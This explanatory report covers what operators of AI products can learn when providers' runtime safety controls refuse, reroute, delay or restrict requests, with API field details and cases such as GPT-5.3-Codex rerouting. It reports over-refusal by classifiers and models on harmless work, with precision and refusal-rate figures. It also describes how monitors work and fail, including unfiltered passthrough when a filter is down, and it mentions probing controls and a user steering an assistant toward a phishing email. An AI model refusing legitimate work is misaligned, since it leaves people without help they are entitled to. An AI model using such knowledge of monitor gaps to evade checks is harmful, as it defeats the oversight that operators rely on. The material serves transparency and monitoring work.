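# What operators of AI products can see of runtime safety controls

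## What is a runtime safety control, and what does it mean for an operator to see it?

A runtime safety control is a mechanism that checks or changes an AI system's inputs, outputs or actions while the system is in use. Safety training, by contrast, shapes a model before its release. The owner of a runtime control can add, tighten or remove it at any time without retraining the model, and two companies can run different controls around the same model. Many companies now build products on large language models (programs that produce text in response to text) that they neither trained nor host, and many of the controls on these products belong to the company that runs the model. A product may refuse a customer's request, slow down or give a weaker answer because of a rule that its seller did not write and may never have read.

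### Provider, operator and end user

The provider is the company that runs the model and sells access to it, usually through an API, an interface that lets one program send requests to another. The operator is the company or person that builds or runs a product on the model, and the end user is the person who uses that product. One person can hold two roles, as when a developer builds an app and is its only user. *Claude’s Constitution*, Anthropic's document on how its Claude models should behave, divides the roles in much the same way. It adds that operators often do not follow conversations as they happen, and that some run automated pipelines with no human in the conversation. By accepting Anthropic's usage policies, operators still take responsibility for appropriate use on their platforms, which is hard to ensure if they cannot see what happens there.

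Suppose a software company sells a tool for managing source code and has a support assistant on its website that runs on a provider's model. The company is the operator, and a customer who uses the assistant is the end user. A customer whose last update failed pastes an error log into the chat and asks what went wrong. The log contains a few commit hashes, the long strings of letters and digits that identify versions of a program's code. The question is harmless, but it can still trigger a safety control. Anthropic's advice on the API filters of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, lists commit hashes and encoded strings among the material that can trigger the filters, because such strings may resemble attempts to disguise a request.

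### The path of one request

The company's application adds its standing instructions, known as the system prompt, to the customer's message and sends both to the provider. The provider runs an input classifier on the text before the model answers. A classifier is a separate model that scores text or actions for a kind of harm and triggers a control if the score passes a threshold. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes its classifiers as Claude models with special prompts or extra training, several of which can run at once, each checking for one type of harm. If the classifier triggers a control, the provider can notify the operator's application but cannot contact the customer directly. The customer sees whatever the company has programmed the application to show. In Microsoft's Azure service, for instance, the application receives an error when the classifiers label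 a prompt unsafe.

Sometimes the provider and the operator share ownership of a control. Microsoft supplies the classifiers on Foundry, its platform for models and agents, and the operator chooses how severe violent or hateful content must be before a control flags it. Operators need Microsoft's approval to switch that detection off.

If the request passes, the model writes an answer, in which it may decline in its own words. Such a refusal results from the model's training and reaches the software company as ordinary text, like any helpful answer. A classifier's refusal comes from a separate system and carries a signal that software can read. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* distinguishes these two kinds of refusal from each other and from requests that fail a validation check and return errors. The company can therefore count classifier refusals automatically. The model's own refusals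 carry no separate signal, because no separate control has acted, so a person or another program has to read the answers to find them.

The provider usually streams the answer, sending it piece by piece as the model writes, while an output classifier checks the text. The provider owns this classifier too, and if it cuts the answer off, it can notify the operator's application in the same stream. By then the customer may have read half a paragraph of instructions for repairing the update. Anthropic advises operators to treat such a fragment as incomplete and discard it, but this does little to help a customer who has already started typing the commands.

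Newer designs separate input checks from output checks less neatly. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes a system that screens all traffic with a probe, which uses little compute and reads the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes on the way to an answer). The probe passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier, which reads the question and answer together because an answer can look harmless on its own. A flag from the probe does not by itself cause a refusal. The probe could therefore flag the customer's error log, the classifier could clear it, and the customer would get a normal answer. It makes sense to say that a control has fired only when it changes the outcome or attaches a label to the response, not whenever one of its components flags an exchange.

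When the answer returns to the software company, the company may run its own filter. *Safety best practices*, a developer guide from ChatGPT's maker, OpenAI, recommends a free moderation tool and mentions a custom filter as the alternative. Databricks, a data-platform company, lets its customers place a filter on the input or the output and have it block the text, clean it up or only log what it would have done. The support assistant's filter might hold back answers that mention other customers' accounts. The company owns this control and can see whatever it chooses to record, and the provider need not know that the control exists.

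The customer at the end of this chain has the least information. They can see the same apology after a block by the provider, a block by the company's own filter, a refusal by the model or a network fault. The company can tell these apart only if its application received and kept the signals that distinguish them.

### What a control can do

The mildest action a control can take is to attach an annotation, a label that reports what a classifier found whether or not anything was blocked. Microsoft lets operators choose either "annotate only" or "annotate and block" for models, but only the second for agents. A control can also withhold the whole answer by blocking it, or stop the answer midway and withhold the rest.

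A fallback re-runs the flagged request on another, usually less capable, model. The customer with the failed update still gets an answer, though it may be worse. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the operator can let Anthropic choose the substitute based on the policy area or name up to three models itself. For some policy areas Anthropic recommends no substitute, and the refusal stands. After a fallback, later questions in the same conversation can go straight to the substitute for about an hour, so a single flag on a pasted log may lower the quality of later answers too.

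A delay is harder to recognise as a safety control because, without a notice, it looks the same to the customer as a slow server. OpenAI may hold back a streamed answer while it runs additional checks. If the answer passes, the text begins to stream; if it fails, no text appears. OpenAI suggests that operators show a loading spinner during the wait. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* states that a notice to users of an extra check does not by itself mean that they have broken the company's rules.

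Some controls restrict a whole account, not just a single request. OpenAI sorts requests to its GPT-5 model by risk, and an organisation that repeatedly sends high-risk requests gets errors and a warning email. If the requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, OpenAI cuts off the organisation's access to the model. If the operator sends a stable, scrambled identifier for each end user, OpenAI can block one person instead of everyone. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes a similar rule for its models with strong hacking capabilities, under which OpenAI may temporarily suspend the entire organisation if the operator sends no identifiers. One suspicious customer of the software company could then cause all the others to lose access to the support assistant. Operators can also restrict accounts, and Anthropic advises them to warn, slow down or suspend users who repeatedly break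 its policies.

If the support assistant is an agent, meaning that it can act through tools as well as write, a control can deny a tool call, such as a command to reset the customer's licence key. On Microsoft's platform, controls for agents can check the user's input, the proposed tool call, what the tool sends back, and the final output. The operator can deny calls too. For sensitive cybersecurity work, OpenAI tells operators to review every proposed call before it runs, and treats that review as separate from its own controls. A provider's check may also come too late to block a call. The system in OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, which looks for agents that have misread their instructions, reviews actions while the agent keeps working. It can stop the conversation, but by then the agent may already have reset the licence key.

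Finally, a control can let the request run but alter the model's input or internal processing. Anthropic wrote in 2025 that when a classifier suspects an attempt to produce spam or malware, the company can automatically add instructions to the system prompt to steer the response. Providers can also add steering vectors, sets of numbers that push the output in some direction, to the model's internal activations. In launch documents for Claude Fable 5, whose wording Willison (2026) preserved on his blog, Anthropic named both methods for a control that users were not meant to see. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company replaced that control with a fallback within two days. These alterations are the hardest for an operator to detect unaided, because the customer gets a fluent answer and neither the customer nor the operator has the unaltered one to compare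 it with.

### Five levels of visibility

"Seeing" a control can mean very different things for an operator. The table sets out five levels of visibility, using the case of the customer whose question about the failed update got no answer.

| Level | What the operator can learn | What the software company would know |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A control exists | The provider screens traffic for certain harms. Whether this had anything to do with the failed chat is a guess. |
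| 2 | It fired on this request | A control ended the chat. The cause was not an outage or the model's own refusal. |
| 3 | The policy area | The control concerned hacking, so the error log, and not some remark about chemicals, is the likely trigger. |
| 4 | The score or threshold | The log landed just over the line, or far over it. |
| 5 | The exact rule and the text that matched | The commit hashes set off a rule about disguised content. |

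Level 1 needs only public documentation, while the higher levels require the provider to send or store something about the individual request. At level 2, the company's support staff know which team to call. At level 3, the company can start fixing the problem, for instance by stripping commit hashes from logs before they reach the model. At level 4, the company can distinguish borderline cases from those the classifier scores as flagrant, and if it sees many borderline cases, it has grounds to ask the provider to review the threshold.

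*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) presents a classifier that anyone can download and run. The paper argues for going beyond level 2 because a yes-or-no verdict is enough to block a request, but operators also need to know why the classifier flagged it. HaloGuard therefore returns the verdict with the main policy category, a confidence value for that category and any other categories that apply. An application can then block a high-confidence case of cyber abuse and send a doubtful request for regulated advice to a stronger classifier or a human reviewer. Operators who run such a classifier themselves automatically get levels 2 to 4. When a provider runs the classifier, the provider decides how much to pass on, and providers differ in what they report.

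Level 5 raises a technical difficulty as well as the question of disclosure. The owner of a list of banned words can show the rule and the text that matched it. A classifier trained on thousands of examples scores the text as a whole, so there may be no single phrase that triggered it. The policy category it assigns is also a prediction, which can be wrong even when the verdict is right. An operator that reads "cyber" in a report learns how the classifier categorized the request, which is weaker evidence than a quotation of the offending line.

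The level can also vary between operators, and between people, for the same control. OpenAI's alerts about agents identify the request and may describe the category of concern, but they contain no transcript. For customers who have arranged that OpenAI keep none of their data, the reason may be missing too, which drops them from level 3 to level 2. According to OpenAI's *Why was my chat paused or ended as a precaution?*, a person using the company's own products can often open an explanation of what the system found, an application on the API receives an error, and an organisation can have alerts sent to a server that it runs. In the software company, the developer who reads the errors may know that a control fired while the support agent does not. The operator does not learn at any of these levels that the customer did anything wrong, because OpenAI states that a flag from this monitoring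 means only that the agent's actions need review.

Operators want the higher levels because of false positives, and providers hesitate to grant them because of probing. A false positive is a legitimate request that a control treats as harmful. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that the question "What is protein?" was enough to move a journalist's chat with Claude Fable 5 to a weaker model, though the fault was gone by the time the article appeared. Anthropic measured a refusal rate of 0.05% on harmless queries for its newer classifiers over a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic. At that rate, a support assistant that receives 100,000 harmless questions a month would wrongly refuse about 50. Probing means sending many requests to learn what triggers a control. Someone who probes can use the same category, score or matching text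 that would help the software company repair its assistant, and the provider may not be able to tell the two customers apart.

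## Why does an operator need to know which control fired?

False positives are one reason an operator needs to know which control fired. Without that information, an operator will also struggle to trace faults and answer customers, and its test results and records may be wrong without anyone noticing. Several of these problems occurred together in February 2026, when OpenAI began sending some requests for its newest coding model to an older one.

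### The GPT-5.3-Codex case

On 5 February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for its coding agent, Codex. It was the first model OpenAI treated as "High" in cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework, the company's rules for dangerous capabilities. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes the label as a precaution, because the company had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that level. The model came with a two-stage monitor. A fast classifier checks whether a text concerns cybersecurity, and if it does, a slower reasoning model rates how risky it is. OpenAI uses the results, among other things, to route some high-risk traffic to a less capable model and to track each account's risk over time.

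Anyone who read the system card could therefore know that the control existed, but it was harder to find out whether it had acted on a particular request. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety*, a documentation page for Codex, names GPT-5.2 as the less capable model. When OpenAI wrote the page, only the latest alpha version of the command-line tool, an early test release, showed a notice if a request went to GPT-5.2. OpenAI expected to add the notice to its other Codex products within days. Until then, the only trace was the name of the responding model in the request logs.

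In *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), a post on the programmers' forum Hacker News, a paying user describes working with GPT-5.3-Codex from the morning of 12 February until the afternoon, when the answers became much slower and felt different. After switching on detailed logging, the user found "gpt-5.2-2025-12-11" in the model field of a response completed at 20:41 UTC. A later commenter reports that the rerouting had returned even though they had verified their identity with OpenAI, the step meant to restore access.

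The model field was useful, but it didn't show whether a classifier had reacted to that request or to something earlier in the account's history. At that stage OpenAI ran many of these checks on whole accounts, so a harmless request could go to the weaker model because of an earlier request. OpenAI wrote that it planned to move to checks on single requests in most cases.

OpenAI gave no percentage for the traffic it rerouted. It expected the measures to affect "a very small portion of traffic" and conceded that they might occasionally catch legitimate work, or work unrelated to cybersecurity. But the share of traffic is a poor measure of the harm, because if a check covers a whole account, one developer can lose the stronger model for everything while the overall share barely changes. *Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) collects complaints from the tool's public issue tracker, including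 those of a developer tidying up a user interface and a competitor in a machine-learning contest. These complaints are self-reported, and outsiders cannot check what triggered the classifier.

Most of these people were using OpenAI's own product, so strictly speaking they were end users. But a firm whose developers work in Codex all day faces much the same questions as an operator does.

### From a silent switch to a visible wait

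OpenAI later handled GPT-5.6 differently. When an additional check runs, Codex displays a notice that the request needs more time, and it may offer a retry with GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster and less capable version, which the user can accept or decline. OpenAI writes that Codex "will not silently switch models through this control", and that the same will hold for ChatGPT. The promise is welcome, but it covers only this control.

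If an account sends many requests that OpenAI's automated systems consider risky, the new checks may run on every request it sends to two versions of GPT-5.6, including requests unrelated to hacking or biology. This period is temporary, but new risky activity can extend it. OpenAI also plans to apply the checks across its products, so security work in Codex could slow down the same person's unrelated requests in ChatGPT. Operators gain less from the change than Codex users do, because OpenAI describes an on-screen notice for Codex but says only that API requests may take longer.

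In September 2025, ChatGPT users noticed that some messages were going to a different model from GPT-4o, the one they had chosen. Digitpatrox's *OpenAI is routing GPT-4o to safety models when it detects harmful activities* quotes Nick Turley, the OpenAI executive in charge of ChatGPT, who said the system might switch to a reasoning model or a version of GPT-5 designed for sensitive or emotional topics. He said the switch was temporary and applied message by message, and that ChatGPT would name the active model if the user asked. Users could not turn the routing off. Naming the model on request helps only people who already suspect a switch, and it is of little use to an operator whose software processes thousands of answers that nobody reads.

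### Finding the cause of a fault

The Hacker News user first noticed slowness, which has many possible causes. In *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, another developer said the new model was about three times slower than its predecessor on launch day and wondered whether heavy load was to blame. On 12 February, less than an hour after the logged reroute, a routine software deployment at OpenAI went wrong. Successful ChatGPT requests fell by about 35% in the worst five minutes, and some Codex operations in the cloud also had trouble, according to an OpenAI incident report (2026). A developer whose Codex misbehaved that day could have been seeing the effects of either a safety control or an outage.

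Without a signal showing which control fired, people guess at the cause. In *Cannot use GPT-5.3-Codex on Codex Cloud*, a user who had tried for three days to reach the new model suspected either a default setting or an error in the system prompt. Someone replied that OpenAI's identity check was to blame. The discussion then turned to why the model was still available in the command-line tool.

People can just as easily blame a safety control that did nothing. GitHub is an operator because it sells a coding assistant, Copilot, that offers models from other companies. On 20 July 2026, GitHub (2026) told customers that errors at an upstream provider were interrupting GPT-5.3-Codex responses and that an automatic reroute was under way. GitHub had taken about half an hour to trace the problem to the provider. A customer who found an unfamiliar model name in the logs that day and remembered what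 happened in February might well have blamed the classifier.

If the software company's support assistant starts failing on questions about updates, the engineers may spend a day checking the network and their own filter, then undo last week's harmless change to the system prompt. A record that the provider's classifier had refused those requests would have saved them the day. Finding the cause is hard even for a company that runs the whole system. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes how OpenAI's Codex team looked into complaints that the product was getting worse and found no single large cause, only shifts in behaviour and some smaller faults. That team could add measuring tools to any part of its own system, while an operator has only what the API returns.

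### Correcting false positives

OpenAI's system card gives some idea of how often a cautious monitor can be wrong. The company tested its monitor's reasoning model on difficult examples that cybersecurity experts had labelled by hand. The relevant measures are recall, the share of risky items that the monitor catches, and precision, the share of its flags that are correct.

| What the monitor judged | Recall | Precision |
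|---|---|---|
| Users' prompts | 77.8% | 37.1% |
| The model's responses | 88.8% | 24.1% |

About 63% of the prompts and 76% of the responses that the monitor flagged in this test did not belong in the risky categories. OpenAI knowingly accepted stopping some low-risk exchanges in order to catch more dangerous ones. These rates do not carry over to everyday use, because OpenAI built the test from past failures and borderline cases. Ordinary requests are easier to judge, which should raise the share of correct flags, but dangerous requests are also much rarer in everyday use, which lowers it. Still, the test leaves little doubt that such a system routinely produces wrong flags, which someone has to find.

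A user who does not know what a warning is about can neither contest it nor avoid a second one. In *My Pro 5x Account Received a False "Cyber Abuse" Warning Email*, a paying Codex user complains that OpenAI's warning did not give enough information to identify the activity that triggered it. The user asks OpenAI to identify the request and the policy, and to say whether a manual review could remove the warning. Only OpenAI can judge whether this warning was wrong.

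When an operator can't tell which control fired, the provider also loses feedback it could use to improve that control. Vaughan quotes a reply to one complaint in which OpenAI's side thanked the developer and said the report would help tune the classifier. Such reports are more useful when they identify a specific request. If the software company can identify the 50 wrong refusals it had in a month, someone can read them side by side and notice the commit hashes. If it knows only that some chats failed, it has no examples to send to the provider.

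### Answering customers and spotting misuse

A customer whose question about a failed update gets no answer will ask the support staff why. If the staff assume an outage, they will advise the customer to try again later. The customer then pastes the same error log, triggers the same classifier, and gets the same advice. If the provider keeps a count of risk, as OpenAI does, each attempt may also bring a restriction closer.

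Repeated attempts can also come from someone with bad intentions. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks a company's travel assistant for a phishing email, supposedly as a security test, and after several refusals gradually steers the conversation towards the same goal. Zhang and colleagues recommend that operators look for clusters of similar requests the system has denied, and for sudden changes in what a user seems to want. An operator can do this only if it knows which requests a control denied and which customer sent them.

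The provider cannot easily do this work alone. It sees the refusals but knows the customer at most by a scrambled identifier, while the operator may know that the customer has had an account for six years and opened a support ticket about a broken update that morning. The operator also has its own access to protect. OpenAI issues warnings and has a person review the case before it suspends a single end user of its cybersecurity models. An operator has to contact support if it thinks a restriction is mistaken and wants it lifted before the seven-day period ends, and it will make a better case if it can explain what the customer was doing.

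### Cost, tests and records

Many applications automatically resend a request that fails. This works for network faults, which tend to pass, but a classifier that blocked a text will probably block it again a second later. If the support assistant is set to retry three times, 1,000 blocked requests a month become 4,000, each with a long error log. Whether the provider charges for them depends on its terms, but the retries still load the operator's servers and keep customers waiting. If requests silently fall back to another model, the waste is harder to find, because the operator doesn't know how often customers get the model it chose for its quality.

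Controls can also make test scores misleading. In OpenAI's own evaluations, GPT-5.2 Thinking appeared to do worse than related models on a set of questions about laboratory work. The OpenAI system card reports that the model declined or only partly answered 30% of the questions, against 0.1% for GPT-5.2-Codex. The gap reflected caution rather than a lack of knowledge, which OpenAI could see because it counted refusals separately. Those refusals came from the models' training, but a classifier's refusal or a reroute distorts a score in the same way.

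Suppose the software company tests GPT-5.3-Codex on 200 programming tasks, 40 of which involve passwords and logins. The model would solve 80% of the tasks if it handled them all, but a classifier sends the 40 security tasks to an older model that solves only half of them, and the total falls to 74%. The engineers will conclude that the new model is weak at security, even though it never received the security tasks. Reroutes distort the results this way because they are concentrated in the categories that the classifier watches. Checking the model name on every response would let the company set those 40 results aside.

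The company should also keep this name in its permanent records. Suppose a client asks in the autumn which model reviewed a faulty login page in February. If the company kept only a record of its settings, it will answer GPT-5.3-Codex, which may be wrong. Vaughan notes that Codex stores model changes in its session files and warns teams with compliance duties that their sessions may run on models they did not configure.

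These records can also reveal that a control has stopped working. Zhang and colleagues suggest recording which rules led to each refusal or removal of private data, so that a company notices when an update accidentally disables one. A filter that fired 30 times a day and then stops firing is worth checking. They also warn that logs can leak. In one of their examples, a travel agent's logging system stores a customer's full card number and security code in plain text. An event record can be useful without the whole conversation, and leaving the conversation out lowers that risk.

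### Gaps between companies

Most of the evidence so far consists of single incidents and forum complaints. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as NIST AI 800-4, draws on broader evidence. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three workshops in April and May 2025 with about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. Two reviewers sorted the participants' remarks by theme, and the team also examined 87 papers.

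One barrier they report is fragmented logging. When the parts of a system run in different places, their logs are hard to gather and use to reconstruct what happened. The support assistant's records, for example, are split between the software company and the provider. Participants also described an immature system for sharing information between companies. One spoke of "information asymmetry in monitoring", and another wanted a common layer for security monitoring that would work across providers. Developers lack information too, and often don't know how people use their models unless operators monitor this and tell them. Sharing also faces legal obstacles, since activity logs may contain personal data that a company cannot share without consent, and privacy commitments to business customers can rule it out.

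The method is well suited to finding out what practitioners find difficult, but it cannot show how often a missing log entry led to a wrong decision. Rao and colleagues also cover every kind of monitoring, and safety controls are a small part of that. They place the logging problem under infrastructure monitoring, which took up a smaller share of the remarks and papers than most other topics. That could mean the problem is minor, or that few people have studied it.

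Zhang and colleagues divide a typical application into eight stages, from the user's first message through tool calls to the final answer, and list what an operator should record at each stage for 14 kinds of threat. They also advise operators to monitor outside models for changes, because a vendor's update can alter the output while the operator's own code stays the same. Theirs is a position paper, so they argue for such monitoring more than they test it. The advice is also limited in practice because operators can log only what the provider passes on.

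### Is a plain "blocked" enough?

Most operators arguably need only a message that a control has blocked the request, since they cannot adjust the provider's classifier. A two-person company with a few hundred chats a week will not study policy categories. Whatever the category, it will apologise and offer to connect the customer with a human. Extra details also take work to store and protect, and some could help an attacker.

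This position is reasonable for an outright refusal, because "blocked" is accurate and lets support staff rule out an outage. It does not fit the Codex case, where requests went through but a weaker model answered them. An operator told only about blocks would have missed this, and would also miss a delay.

An operator needs more than the word "blocked" even to report a mistaken block. When a clearly harmless request is blocked repeatedly, OpenAI asks people to send its support team the exact safety message, the model and product, the date and time with the time zone, the request ID if there is one, and a short description of the task. An operator that stored only "blocked" could supply almost none of this. OpenAI's list does not include a classifier score or the matching rule.

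A small operator can therefore manage with four facts: which request was affected, when, what the control did and which model answered. With these it can trace a fault, stop pointless retries, clean up its test results and keep accurate records. Knowing the policy area helps once there are enough refusals to compare, or when one customer keeps triggering controls. For example, the operator should probably fix the assistant if someone who pastes error logs gets three cybersecurity flags, but should look more closely at the customer if a chat about software updates gets three biology flags. This evidence provides less support for disclosing scores and exact rules. The Codex user who received the warning email wanted to know which request and policy were involved, but did not ask for a score.

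## What does the provider's response say when a control fires?

Most of what an operator can learn about a blocked request is in fields of the response that software can read. Every web response carries an HTTP status code, which is 200 for a success and 400 or higher for an error. Providers add a stop reason, which records why the model's text ended, and sometimes other fields about the control. Providers use these fields so differently that the software company would need different code for each service to detect that a control had stopped its customer's question about the failed update.

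### Anthropic's refusal signal

In 2025, when one of Anthropic's streaming classifiers refused a request, the response gave the stop reason "refusal" but no message, so the operator had to write one for the customer. This was level 2, because the operator knew that a classifier had ended the chat but not why. The refused question stayed in the conversation, and later questions were refused too until the application removed or rewrote that turn, so one pasted log could make the whole conversation unusable if the application ignored the refusal. Anthropic published a test string that triggers a refusal, so operators could check their handling without writing anything harmful.

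The signal became more informative in June 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. A refusal now comes with an object called `stop_details`, which holds a category and a short explanation. *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5* (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026) lists three categories at launch: offensive cybersecurity, biology, and attempts to extract the model's reasoning. Anthropic has since added one for work on competing AI models and one for the rest of its usage policy. For the pasted error log, the software company would probably see "cyber" and a sentence about possible cyber harm, which is level 3. Anthropic advises operators to display the explanation but not to have software search it for keywords, because the wording can change.

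The category can point to a fault in the operator's own work. Suppose the software company's system prompt tells the assistant to fill in a "reasoning" field before each answer, so that engineers can check it later. Anthropic lists such fields among the common causes of refusals in the category `reasoning_extraction`. The engineers can fix the problem by changing the prompt, since the customers have done nothing unusual. With only the bare signal of 2025, they might have looked for the cause in the customers' messages.

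Sometimes the category and the explanation are both null (empty). This happens when a refusal does not match any named category. Anthropic describes the null as normal and permanent, so waiting or resending the request to get a value will not work. The operator is back at level 2 for that request. Code that checks for a category to detect refusals will mistake these refusals for ordinary answers that happen to be empty.

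When a classifier refuses a request, Anthropic returns status 200, which means the server handled the request successfully. Many companies monitor their systems by counting errors, and that count will miss these refusals. Refusals are even easier to overlook in batches, where the provider processes requests later and returns the results together. Anthropic gives a refused item in a batch the result type "succeeded", and the refusal appears only in the stop reason and the `stop_details` object inside the result.

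It is less clear whether the "refusal" stop reason always comes from a classifier. In 2025, Anthropic returned the model's own refusals as ordinary text but planned to give all refusals the same stop reason. Bricken and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that the model's own refusals also appear as "refusal", and that the category identifies the classifier if one was involved. Anthropic's current documentation links this stop reason only to classifiers. An operator can safely record every such response as declined, but should name a classifier as the cause only if the response contains a category.

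### A fallback response, field by field

A fallback is harder to spot than a refusal because the customer gets an answer that looks normal at first glance. In an example from Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 declines a request and Claude Opus 4.8 answers it.

| Field | Value in the example | What the operator learns |
|---|---|---|
| `model` | Claude Opus 4.8 | Which model wrote the answer |
| First block of `content` | A `fallback` block, from Claude Fable 5 to Claude Opus 4.8 | Where one model handed over to the other |
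| `trigger` in that block | Refusal, "cyber" | Why the first model declined |
| `stop_reason` | `end_turn` | The answer ended normally |
| `stop_details` | null | The final outcome was not a refusal |
| `usage.iterations`, first entry | `message`, Claude Fable 5, 535 tokens in, 0 out | The first model declined before it wrote anything |
| `usage.iterations`, second entry | `fallback_message`, Claude Opus 4.8, 412 tokens in, 264 out | The second model served the answer |

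Code that looks only for refusals will count this response as an ordinary success, because the stop reason is normal and `stop_details` is empty. The category is now in the handoff marker, the `fallback` block at the start of the content. In the example that Bricken and colleagues published in June, the marker included the two models' names but no reason. Now that the marker also includes the trigger, a fallback reaches level 3 as well.

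The record of attempts, `usage.iterations`, can contain information that appears nowhere else. Suppose the classifier stops Claude Fable 5 after 80 tokens. If the application asked for the whole answer at once, the API drops those tokens, and the second model starts without seeing them. The rest of the response looks as if the first model declined immediately, but that model's entry in `usage.iterations` shows 80 output tokens.

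With streaming, the customer keeps the text that has already appeared. The handoff marker arrives mid-stream and the second model continues from the partial answer, so two models may have written the repair instructions the customer reads. The stream's first event contains the name of the model the operator requested, so a program that records the model at that point, as many would, will record the wrong one. Anthropic tells operators to take the name from the marker and from the record of attempts in the final event.

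If the first model declines before writing anything, the stream begins with the substitute's name and the marker. It also begins later than usual, because the wait includes the declined attempt. In June, such a handoff produced no event in the stream, according to Bricken and colleagues, so Anthropic has made its controls easier to see here too within a few months.

After a fallback, the API can send later turns in the same conversation straight to the substitute for about an hour. No model has declined these turns, so their responses contain no handoff marker. If the customer with the failed update then asks five questions about invoices and licence keys, and the substitute answers them all, an operator that counts markers will record one fallback, although the weaker model wrote six answers. The five later responses still name the model that answered, and each has a `fallback_message` entry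 but no entry for the requested model. They don't repeat the category, so the application has to keep it from the first response. Anthropic doesn't promise that the direct routing will last the hour, and the requested model may answer again on any turn.

A response can have a `fallback_message` entry even when the customer got no answer. If every model on the operator's list declines, the response is the last model's refusal, which also has this entry. Anthropic's sample code therefore also checks the stop reason before reporting that a fallback served the response.

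A refusal can also have two causes. If a classifier declines a request and the substitute model is overloaded or has reached its rate limit, the API skips the second attempt and returns the first refusal, with a `recommended_model` field that names a model to try directly. Retrying makes sense in this case, provided the application sends the request to the recommended model and not to the one that refused.

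### OpenAI's error codes

OpenAI's cybersecurity controls return an error with the code `cyber_policy`. The code applies to models OpenAI rates High or Critical for cybersecurity, which it lists as GPT-5.6 Cyber and GPT-6 Cyber. For most customers, the error signals a loss of access rather than a problem with the request that receives it. OpenAI returns it after suspicious activity crosses a threshold and OpenAI temporarily revokes a user's or a whole organisation's access to the model.

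If the software company ran its support assistant on one of these models, a customer who asked how to change a menu's colour could receive `cyber_policy` because of what someone else had typed earlier in the week. The code gives the policy area, so the operator is at level 3 for the restriction itself. But the code doesn't identify the earlier requests that led to the restriction, and an engineer who examines the menu question will find nothing wrong with it.

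For customers with zero data retention, whose content OpenAI does not store, the same code has a second meaning. OpenAI also checks their requests one at a time and may return `cyber_policy` for a single request that looks suspicious. That page does not explain the difference, but OpenAI probably has to act at once because it cannot go back to content it never stored. These customers get a more immediate signal than others, but the code alone does not show whether OpenAI has flagged one request or restricted access. The operator can examine a flagged request, but has to contact support or wait if access is restricted. An ordinary request from the same user a moment later should help to tell the two apart, because a restriction would block that one too.

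In its guidance for these customers, OpenAI warns that the error may arrive among the other events of a stream. The server sends the HTTP status before the answer begins, so the application has already recorded a success when the error arrives. A program that checks only the status code for errors may mistake the interrupted answer for a dropped connection and retry.

Some other OpenAI controls return their own signal, and others return none. Once OpenAI has blocked an end user from GPT-5, every later request from that user returns an `identifier blocked` error. OpenAI may also delay a response while it runs additional checks, but it describes no field that reports the delay. The operator learns from the documentation that such checks exist (level 1), but can only guess whether one caused a particular wait.

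When OpenAI's monitoring for agents that have misread their instructions stops a request, it returns status 403 with the code `misalignment_policy_violation`. OpenAI can stop requests sent through its Responses API if they use one of three mechanisms that preserve the context of a conversation. Without such a mechanism, it can alert the operator but does not stop the conversation automatically. The monitoring does not cover the older Chat Completions API, so the absence of this code there is not evidence that an operator's agent has never caused concern.

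The alerts contain a field called `request_paused`. According to OpenAI, it shows only whether the system registered a block for the request. Despite its name, it does not confirm that the response stopped running.

### Microsoft's severity labels

When Microsoft's filter on Azure blocks a prompt, the application receives status 400 with the code `content_filter`, as Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* explains. When it blocks the model's answer, the application receives status 200, and only the finish reason is `content_filter`. An operator that counts only errors will therefore miss the blocked answers. If an application requests several answers at once, the filter may withhold one and pass the rest, so the application has to check the finish reason of each.

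The error for a blocked prompt can contain much more than a code. In an example from Microsoft's *Content filtering*, the response rates the prompt "high" for hate and self-harm, "medium" for violence and "safe" for sexual content, and marks hate, self-harm and violence as filtered. The possible ratings are safe, low, medium and high. The operator chooses the rating at which filtering begins, so it knows both the prompt's rating and the threshold. This is a coarse form of level 4, because two quite different texts can both be rated "medium".

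Microsoft can attach the same labels to responses that it did not block. Suppose a customer writes that the installer "hangs until I kill the process" and the classifier rates this as mild violence. The assistant answers as usual, and the response includes the category with severity "low" and `filtered` set to false. If many ordinary support questions get this label, the company running the assistant can see that a stricter filter would leave those customers without answers. In annotate-only mode, the control adds labels but blocks nothing at any severity.

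For some other detectors, such as those for prompt attacks, Microsoft returns two true-or-false values instead of a severity. `detected` means the classifier found something, and `filtered` means the control removed it. A program that treats every detection as a block will report too many blocks if the operator has chosen only to annotate. The detector for personal data adds a third value, `redacted`. The detector for code copied from public sources also returns an example of a repository where the code appears, along with its licence. This comes close to level 5, since a developer can open the repository and compare the code.

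A missing label is weak evidence that a text is clean. Annotations may be missing because the operator has not enabled them or uses an old version of the API. More seriously, if Microsoft's filter is down or too slow, the request goes through unfiltered. The operator gets an ordinary answer with status 200, and the only sign of the failure is an error object with the code `content_filter_error` in the filter results, which Microsoft advises operators to check for. Few fields on any of these services report that a control failed to act, and an operator that promised its own clients filtered answers would want to know.

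Microsoft normally holds back each chunk of streamed text until the filter clears it. With an asynchronous filter, the text goes out immediately and the labels follow. Microsoft's *Content streaming* guarantees the signal within about 1,000 characters of the offending passage, so a customer may read a long paragraph before it arrives. Microsoft once reserved this mode for approved customers and now offers it to all. It suggests that applications remove text they have already shown to customers.

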